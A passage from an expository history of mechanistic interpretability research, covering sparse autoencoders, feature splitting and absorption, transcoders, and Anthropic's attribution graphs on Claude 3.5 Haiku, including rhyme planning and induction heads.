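| ReLU, bias of −1.2 | 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) | 1.44 |
| TopK, $k=1$ | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold of 1.5 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |

TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU with the same number of active features, and Gao and colleagues found that its advantage grew with dictionary size. But TopK gives every token the same number of features, however simple or complicated the text. JumpReLU and BatchTopK let the number vary between tokens. BatchTopK does this by applying the limit to a whole batch of tokens.

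### First results on small language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), including Sharkey, built directly on Conjecture's work. They studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, focusing mainly on the residual stream. Their dictionaries had between half and eight times as many features as the stream had dimensions. They trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, and a run took less than an hour on one GPU.

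Even these dictionaries had thousands of features, too many to study the way Nick Cammarata had studied curve detectors. The team therefore used an automated labelling method that OpenAI had published a few months earlier. Two of its inventors, Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, had worked on InceptionV1. In this method, GPT-4 describes each feature based on passages that activate it strongly. A second model, here GPT-3.5, uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

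By this measure, the features were on average easier to interpret than individual dimensions of the stream, random directions, or directions from two standard statistical methods. But the scores were not high. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The advantage over the other methods shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that this could be partly because the labelling model didn't see the features' effects on the output, which may be an easier way to explain features in late layers.

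They also borrowed tests from the work on circuits. On the IOI task, they patched features instead of attention heads, using ACDC to choose the order. Changing the model's answer took fewer sparse features than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The features were easy to label, and this result showed that they were also useful for locating a behaviour.

### A one-layer transformer at Anthropic

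Anthropic's team had meanwhile tried all three remedies for superposition that it had proposed in 2022. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why the team gave up on the first, training models without superposition.

Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, only one is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Training therefore favours the second, polysemantic neuron, even though one neuron can't hold anything in superposition. Brian Chen, who devised this example, also trained language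 models in which neurons usually fired alone, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic.

The remaining option was dictionary learning. More powerful algorithms than the sparse autoencoder were available, but the team worried that they might find features the model itself could not access. A sparse autoencoder's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features. Sparse autoencoders could also handle very large datasets. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's group with concentrating on this method when their own team was exploring it as one of several.

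*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham's team had used. More data made the features look sharper. The team had no single measure of whether a dictionary was good, so it relied on a combination of measures. It also used toy models with known features, which it called crucial to its early progress.

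The team studied a few features closely, much as the vision group had done with curve detectors. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The team weighted activations by their size, a method it took from the work on curve detectors. It also used its 2021 analysis of paths through a transformer to calculate the feature's effect on the output, and found that the feature raises the scores of Arabic characters. This is particularly good evidence because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, without any information about their effect on the output.

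The team had picked these features because they were easy to test. For a fairer sample, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, because the SoLU study had relied too much on the strongest ones. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. He was the only human rater, but the difference is very large, and Claude's automated ratings showed the same pattern. When Claude guessed from a description which output tokens a feature or neuron promotes, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

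Bricken and colleagues ended by describing what remained as "a difficult engineering and scaling problem". For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as large would require an autoencoder with about 20 billion parameters.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published their results eight months later. They present dictionary learning as the natural method to try if one believes that features are directions and that models store them in superposition. Superposition was therefore still an assumption. The method's success makes superposition more plausible, but the team hadn't tested it separately in Sonnet.

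They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training took less compute, and they expected to find abstract features in the middle of the model.

At this size, finding good settings by trial and error on the full run would have taken too much compute. The team instead borrowed scaling laws from language-model training, where researchers fit a curve to many small runs and use it to plan a large one. The compute needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. When the team divided compute optimally between the two, the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the optimal number of features grew slightly faster than the optimal number of steps. The team used these trends to choose the length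 of the largest run and the range of learning rates to try. The technique came from people who train large models, of whom Anthropic had many, rather than from research on small models' internals.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee better features, so the team had Claude 3 Opus score random samples of features and neurons. The features scored much higher. Of the features checked, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the autoencoder had not merely rediscovered neurons.

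Some features were far more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One fires on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and other programming errors. Several features each respond to the same concept in different languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

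Most features in the largest dictionary were also dead, meaning that they had not fired once in 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. The largest therefore had about 12 million working features, only around four times as many as the middle one, despite being eight times the size. A dead feature has no effect on the loss, so ordinary training does not revive it. Bricken's team had periodically reset such features to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly.

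### Steering and the Golden Gate Bridge

To find out whether features affect what Sonnet does, Templeton's team fixed them at chosen values while the model was running. If feature $i$ currently has the value $f_i(x)$, setting it to $c$ changes the residual stream to

$$x'=x+\big(c-f_i(x)\big)\,d_i .$$

Cunningham's team had used the same formula for patching, with $c$ taken from another sentence. When $c$ is instead set to a large number, $d_i$ acts as a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers had already found steering vectors by other means, but the autoencoder supplied millions of candidate directions without anyone first having to say which concepts to look for.

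The most famous of these features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language the team tried. When the team held it at ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

The programming features had more precise effects. When the team set the error feature to three times its maximum, Sonnet made up an error message for code that worked. When they set it to a large negative value, Sonnet ignored a real bug and gave the output the correct code would have produced. When they raised a feature that represents addition while Sonnet was reading a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function adds its inputs.

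These were real predictions, because the team had interpreted each feature from texts where it was active and then changed it in texts where it was not. But ten times a feature's normal maximum is far outside its range in ordinary use, so the resulting behavior shows an effect the feature can have without establishing its usual role. The evidence for the addition feature is stronger, because when Sonnet ran code that actually involved addition, a gradient-based estimate placed this feature among the ten that contributed most to the answer.

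### GPT-4 and Gemma Scope

OpenAI's paper followed in June 2024, with Goh again a co-author. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Only 7% of the features in their largest dictionary were dead, compared with as many as 90% in tests without two changes: initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

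The team also fitted scaling laws for the number of features and the number active at once. It found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so a dictionary size that works for one generation of models may be too small for the next.

Gao and colleagues were more suspicious of automated labels than earlier teams were. They describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that predicts activity on every "stop" gets a high score, although it is much too broad. Such mistakes become more serious in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. The team tried a method that needs less compute, describes features as patterns of tokens and can check for overly broad descriptions. They also tested whether single features could predict the labels in 61 classification datasets, covering topics such as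 sentiment and language. Larger dictionaries generally did better on both, although the second test relies on researchers knowing which features a model ought to have.

Also in 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders for other researchers to use. It covers every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million features. Tom Lieberum and Arthur Conmy, who had both worked on circuits, helped build it. OpenAI had already released autoencoders for GPT-2 small, but Gemma Scope let researchers experiment on more capable models without paying to train their own dictionaries.

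### Splitting and absorption

The features an autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a code that a neuron in the SoLU work had also responded to. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One fired mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third, which puzzled the team at first, on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. The next dictionary, with 16,384 features, had many more. One dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

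Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting and thought it might be harmless. If similar features sit close together, a small dictionary summarizes what a large one shows in detail, and researchers don't need to find the right number of features. There may not even be a right number. When Cunningham's team varied the penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, and no setting seemed to fit best. The team took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition. That is a problem for the original plan of listing every feature in a model, since the list would depend on a setting the researcher chose.

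Feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is a more serious problem. Suppose a model represents the word "short" with two perpendicular directions, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself, each with strength 1. A dictionary with one feature for each direction has an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary can instead have a single "short" feature that points halfway between the two directions. This feature reconstructs the activation exactly with a strength of $\sqrt2$, so the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. The "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on "short", although the model still represents that the word starts with S.

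TopK and JumpReLU don't remove this incentive, because one active feature is still sparser than two. Matryoshka autoencoders, from 2025, try to reduce it by nesting small dictionaries inside a large one and requiring each to reconstruct the activations on its own. The general features in the smallest dictionary then can't leave out cases for more specific features to cover.

The usual checks are bad at catching absorption. The texts on which "starts with S" fires would all contain words that start with S, so reading them would reveal nothing wrong. Finding the gaps requires checking whether the feature fires whenever it should, which Templeton's team found much harder to measure. Bricken's team had seen something similar but had not named it. The team's Arabic feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", but a different Arabic feature did.

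### Unexplained error

No dictionary rebuilds a model's activations perfectly. The teams measured the shortfall in such different ways that their results are hard to compare:

| Study | What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Perplexity of Pythia-70M with one layer's activations rebuilt | Rises from 25 to 40 |
| Bricken and colleagues | Share of the MLP layer's benefit that survives | 79% with 4,096 features, 94.5% with 131,072 |
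| Templeton and colleagues | Share of the variation in Sonnet's activations that the dictionary explains | At least 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | Compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-4 with rebuilt activations | 10% of GPT-4's |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a rise from 25 to 40 adds 0.47 to the loss, which is a lot.

The GPT-4 result depends heavily on the choice of measure. The more usual method compares the damage from the autoencoder with the damage from setting the activations to zero, and by this measure the same dictionary recovers 98.2% of the performance. Setting the residual stream to zero wrecks the model, though, so even a poor dictionary scores well. The comparison with training compute gives a much worse result, which supports Greenblatt's worry that the last few per cent may contain most of what makes a large model impressive.

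Bigger dictionaries reduce the error but may never remove it. The scaling curves for GPT-4 fitted much better when Gao's team added a constant for error that would remain however many features the dictionary had. Some of this remaining error could be noise that doesn't matter, or it could be structure that a sum of directions can't describe. A low error also wouldn't show that an autoencoder had found anything useful. With TopK set to one feature and an unlimited dictionary, it could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each its own entry.

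### The method in 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders and are still trying to fix their flaws. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (March 2026) describes them as a scalable way to break activations into interpretable features, much as the 2023 papers did. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes another change to the training. Barez and colleagues list dead and duplicate features, feature splitting, feature absorption and inconsistent results across random seeds as continuing problems.

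Sparse autoencoders have been applied well beyond circuits. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites attempts to use their features to filter training data, search documents, remove knowledge from models and make them refuse requests. The early papers mostly didn't test whether sparse autoencoders do these jobs better than simple baselines.

Many researchers have turned to transcoders to trace computations. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computes one set of features from another. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so researchers can use its features in place of the layer's neurons when tracing a computation through the model.

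## Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025–2026

The work on Chinchilla showed that circuits are hard to describe in terms of whole attention heads and MLP layers, because each can have many functions. Sparse autoencoder features are narrower, and in 2024 researchers began to build circuits from them. Anthropic followed in March 2025 with attribution graphs, which it used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight production model.

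### Circuits made of features

The most direct approach was to apply existing methods to sparse autoencoder features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They then wrote each activation vector as the autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error term for what the reconstruction missed. Because this sum is exact, they could treat features and errors as parts of the model and estimate the effect of patching each one. Attribution patching worked well except in the earliest layers, where its estimates were too low, so they used integrated gradients with ten points instead.

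The main test was subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage. An error node stands for a whole vector instead of one direction, and removing the residual-stream errors badly damaged the circuits. "Neuron" also meant any single dimension of the vectors studied, including residual-stream dimensions, which need not mean anything on their own. Arora and colleagues later found that about 100 ordinary MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on the same benchmark.

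Marks and colleagues wanted a circuit small enough to label by hand, so they raised their threshold until 86 nodes remained for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". In one pathway, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In another, features that detect the boundary of the clause help carry this information past "managers". The account makes sense, but the 86 nodes recover only 21% of the model's performance.

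The team also used a circuit to correct a classifier it had trained to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 62% of the time and their gender 87% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender. A person then read the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task. This raised the match with profession to 88.5% and cut the match with gender to 54%, close to chance, without any balanced training data.

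### Transcoders and fixed connections

These circuits still ran through the original MLP layers, where the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else in the prompt. For example, patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one prompt. On another prompt, English surnames might activate the later feature too, or Polish surnames might not. Averaging over many prompts shows the general pattern but not what happened on any one of them.

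Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by replacing the MLP layer. Their transcoder has the same form and L1 penalty as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to match the MLP layer's output instead of its own input. Each feature $i$ reads the layer's input with a vector $e_i$, has an activation $z_i$, and writes a vector $d_i$ to the output.

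With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, feature $i$ contributes to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, by

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

The product $d_i\cdot e_j$ stays fixed across prompts, while the activation $z_i$ varies. This product is a virtual weight like those Elhage's team calculated for small transformers in 2021, but it connects learned features instead of neurons and heads. When an attention head carries information from another token, the contribution also depends on the head's attention share and OV matrix.

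Researchers can interpret some features without looking at text that activates them. Multiplying a feature's input vector by each token's embedding shows which tokens directly activate it. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP layer, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Polish surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. This suggests that transcoders' simpler connections didn't make their features harder to interpret, though the difference is too small to favour transcoders.

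### Building a stand-in for the model

Anthropic's method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues developed it on an 18-layer research model as well as Haiku. Because features can write to later layers as well as their own, the rebuilt output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is a sum over features from every layer up to that point:

$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell}\sum_i a_i^{k}\,d_i^{\,k\to\ell},$$

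where $a_i^k$ is the activation of feature $i$ in layer $k$ and $d_i^{\,k\to\ell}$ is the vector it writes to layer $\ell$.

Features need to write to several layers because models often repeat a step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer gave a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read. But if the original model works through the chain, the cross-layer transcoder gets the same result in a different way.

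The next step is to replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder's features, leaving attention unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. The research model's replacement predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts when it used their largest dictionary, which had 10 million features. The prompts were harder than average, because the team kept only those where the model was right but less than 80% confident. Haiku's replacement model is probably worse. Its largest dictionary had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, yet its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

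The replacement model's output differs from the original's half the time, which makes it unreliable for explaining any particular answer, so the team builds a local version for each prompt with two corrections. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the original MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. These corrections make the outputs match exactly for any transcoder, regardless of its quality, so the match is not evidence that the two models work alike.

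The attribution-graph method draws on the 2021 study of attention-only transformers for more than frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues say the study also discussed an extension to MLP layers that is essentially what they do.

### From one node to a graph

Once attention and rescaling are fixed, the path from one feature to the next involves only adding and multiplying by constants. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

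$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

the source's activation times a virtual weight. That weight measures how well the source's output, after travelling along the residual stream and through any frozen attention heads, matches the vector with which the target reads the stream. Tokens and error terms are nodes too, and can have edges to later features.

Suppose a target feature has these three inputs (the numbers are invented):

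| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Feature B | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.3 |

The edges add up to the target's pre-activation, its value before the threshold:

$$1.2-0.5+0.3=1.0 .$$

If the target feature's threshold is 0.8, the feature is active with a value of 1.0. Without feature A, the sum would be −0.2, so the graph predicts that switching off A also switches off the target. Without the error term, the sum would be 0.7, and the target would wrongly stay inactive.

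Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, most of them unimportant. To decide which to keep, the program ignores the signs and converts each node's inputs to shares, here 60%, 25% and 15%. It multiplies the shares along every path to the output and adds up the paths. If the target supplies 40% of the input to the predicted token, A gets $0.6\times0.4=24\%$ of the influence by this route. With $P$ as the matrix of shares, the sum over paths of all lengths is

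$$P+P^2+P^3+\dots=(I-P)^{-1}-I .$$

The program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, but the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. For one acronym prompt, 55 nodes remained.

Researchers then group similar features by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym "NDAG", so the team treats the three as one. Grouping is needed partly because of feature splitting. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The team also tried automatic grouping methods, but none was good enough,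 so the readable version of a graph depends a lot on human judgement.

The last step is to test the graph on the original model. The researchers change the activations of a group of features and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Setting the activations to zero often has too little effect, so they usually have to set them to a negative multiple of their normal values. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

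### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study a range of behaviours in Haiku. In one of their best-tested cases, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

In the graph for "rabbit", important features were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The team had expected the model to improvise, choosing a word that both rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line. Features on the "it" of "grab it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then fed into features at the end of the second line that promoted "rabbit".

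To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They also traced the word "like", in the middle of the line, partly to the "rabbit" features, which promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features produced a transition that suited "habit" instead. When Haiku rewrote the whole line after such interventions, it wrote a different sentence that led up to the new word.

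The team injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The scoring may have been a little generous, because one of the lines listed for "rabbit" ends in "timid hare". But hardly any of these lines would have ended in either word by chance.

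The suppression experiments are better evidence of planning than the injection experiments, because suppressing a feature that was already active shows that the model was using it. Injecting a strong feature shows only that it can control a line. It is less clear how often Haiku plans. The team found features for planned words in about half the poems it examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

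A simpler case later became a standard example for other groups. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the team replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The cases in the paper are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They fairly call the cases existence proofs, because the cases show that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme or works in two steps, but not how much of its behaviour has similar explanations.

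### How well the graphs predict interventions

A method that is often wrong could still produce some successful case studies, so broader tests matter. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. This makes graphs a useful source of hypotheses, but researchers still have to test a particular edge before relying on it.

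In these experiments the team kept attention frozen and fixed the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so a direct edge from one feature to the next was almost certain to show the predicted effect. Effects further downstream are more informative. If A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A will lower B more or less automatically, but C and the output may not follow. The team also often tried several layers as the end point for a change and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely. However, for the Haiku cases it chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects.

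Another experiment made the same small changes to the original model and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects on the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The effects differed more in later layers, especially in size, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. The long chains in a graph are usually the interesting part, but these results suggest they are less trustworthy than the short steps.

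### Compared with activation patching

A researcher who uses patching must begin with a question, because they have to choose what to alter in the prompt. An attribution graph can be built from a single prompt, and its nodes are features whose meaning a researcher can usually guess from the texts that activate them. In the couplet, someone who suspected planning could have patched the line break with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. This might well have changed the last word, but it would not have revealed two candidate words. The team had expected improvisation, so it might not have tried this patch at all.

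Patching changes the model itself and needs no training beforehand, whereas an attribution graph describes a replacement model that takes a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a dictionary of 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and that training one of 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,800 hours. They found that transcoders gave clearly better graphs than the model's own neurons with the weak activations removed. But if Arora's team is right that neurons are sparse enough when researchers choose them by attribution, the replacement model may not be worth the compute.

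Freezing attention also hides any behaviour that depends on where the model attends, such as induction or answering multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answered "B". The graph traced this answer to features for text that follows "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified B as the correct option. Older methods had explained more of this task in Chinchilla, where Lieberum's team identified heads that attend to the correct letter and partly worked out how they do it.

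A graph also doesn't show features that would have been active if something had not suppressed them. By default, Haiku activates features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names switch them off. To find these features, the team compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs to be key to many future analyses, which would then again need the altered prompt that patching had always required.

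Other graphs contain too much error to trace anything. Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

### Back to reading weights

Part of the virtual weights behind an attribution graph doesn't change between prompts. In principle, researchers could read this part the way the vision team read InceptionV1's weights.

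The difficulty is interference, which gives almost every pair of features some virtual weight, even if the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues examined the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many had no obvious relation to games. In a sample of 1,000 features, a significant share of even the largest positive weights linked features that never fired together in about 150 million tokens.

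They got more sensible lists by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly its two features fire together:

$$V'_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij},$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over text. Unfortunately, this also discards real inhibition. If one feature reliably keeps another switched off, the two never fire together and the connection counts as zero.

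The original circuits work was clearly a model for this research. Ameisen and colleagues describe circuits built from transcoders as "closer in spirit to the original circuits vision" of Olah and his co-authors, but say that attention patterns and other prompt-specific quantities make these circuits less general. They consider their graphs to fall short of their own standard, which is that the connections should hold for all inputs.

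### Replications on open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Haiku experiments, because the company has not released the model's weights. Other groups have instead tried the method on open models, most of them far smaller. In their joint post of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that these groups reproduced many of the original findings. For example, Gemma 2 2B also gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas, while a parallel shortcut skips the Texas step.

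Two findings concern behaviours the Haiku study had not covered. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller studied how Llama 3.2 1B processes "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". They found features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and changing these features changed how the model continued. Researchers at Goodfire returned to an old test case in which GPT-2 completes the dates of a war that began in 1711. Some features promoted large numbers whatever the first year was, while others responded only to years ending in a number close to 11. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for the task.

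Goodfire's researchers noticed that this picture differed from the circuit earlier researchers had found for the same task. They suggested that training for sparsity may favour narrow features, in which case some of the detail comes from the transcoder rather than GPT-2. The same doubt applies to number representations. Other researchers have evidence that models arrange numbers in a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs show separate features instead. Lindsey and colleagues write in the joint post that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures like this, because they are trained to preserve information, not geometry.

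The post also compared designs on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than single-layer ones, even with about the same number of parameters, but the gap was not dramatic. The researchers then trained the transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. This reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but surprisingly, the share of influence that the graphs could trace through features back to the input fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

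These replications make it unlikely that the method depends on a peculiarity of Anthropic's software. They were not fully independent, since members of the original team co-wrote the post and Anthropic Fellows built one of the main libraries. The behaviours in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku, so the replications give little support to the more striking findings, such as planning.

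### Adding attention

Explaining attention is harder than explaining MLP layers because an attention score depends on two tokens at once. If features with activations $f_a$ and directions $d_a$ make up the residual stream at one position, and features with activations $g_b$ and directions $d_b$ make it up at another, the score between the positions is

$$\Big(\sum_a f_a d_a\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK}\Big(\sum_b g_b d_b\Big)=\sum_{a,b} f_a\,g_b\,\big(d_a^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_b\big).$$

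Each term in the attention score belongs to a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. With 200 active features at each position, there are 40,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues anticipated this large number of pairs in March 2025. They also worried that one behaviour could be spread over several heads, so reading each head's QK circuit separately might be misleading.

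By August 2025, researchers had proposed extending attribution graphs to attention, but nobody had reproduced the method on open models. OpenMOSS has since built "complete replacement models", which replace the attention layers as well as the MLP layers. Their attention features come from low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). Neuronpedia now generates attribution graphs with these attention features for Qwen3-1.7B, and its demonstration uses the Dallas prompt again.

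## Which early findings hold in large models, 2024–2026

The first attribution graphs did not explain attention, although small-model researchers had explained it better than any other part of the transformer. Induction heads, the attention heads that small models use to continue a repeated phrase, were therefore a hard test for the new tools.

### Induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues tried the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". Their graph linked features on the first "Sally" to features that make the model say "Sally". The model attended to the first "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it, but the graph didn't show this. Earlier methods could show it in two-layer models, and they conceded that the case might be seen as "a kind of regression".

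Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled the gap by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. They found that Haiku repeats "Sally" in two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend back to "Aunt" and add features meaning roughly "this is the name of an aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads use those features to attend to "Sally" and copy the name. When the team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the input that determines where these later heads attend, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names instead.

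This is broadly the mechanism from 2021, with some differences. The earlier heads attend to "Aunt" because they match first names with titles, and not simply because "Aunt" is the previous token. The later heads also generally tend to attend to names. The team had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads took over, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. When the team froze attention in the other heads, it needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

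In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied Haiku's attention heads on ordinary text and found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copy literally, while later ones match more loosely. One of them matches rhymes, so at the end of a line that finishes with "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in the poem. Its QK circuit matches the vowel sound instead of the word, but its OV circuit copies the line break, just as a literal induction head would. Olsson and colleagues had suggested a looser rule of this kind in 2022, based on a few examples.

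This confirms that induction heads and their basic two-step mechanism exist in a production model. The intervention on the aunt features could have failed, but it removed the behaviour the mechanism was supposed to produce.

### How much in-context learning they explain

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many later researchers instead test few-shot learning, where a prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question.

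An early test seemed to support the proposal. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the strongest induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by replacing their outputs with averages. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. In one task, the model had to label a sequence of letters "Foo" if it repeated like "Q A Q A" and "Bar" if it did not. In another, the labels depended on categories of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B had these accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

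| Task | All heads | Without 1%, induction | Without 1%, random | Without 3%, induction | Without 3%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
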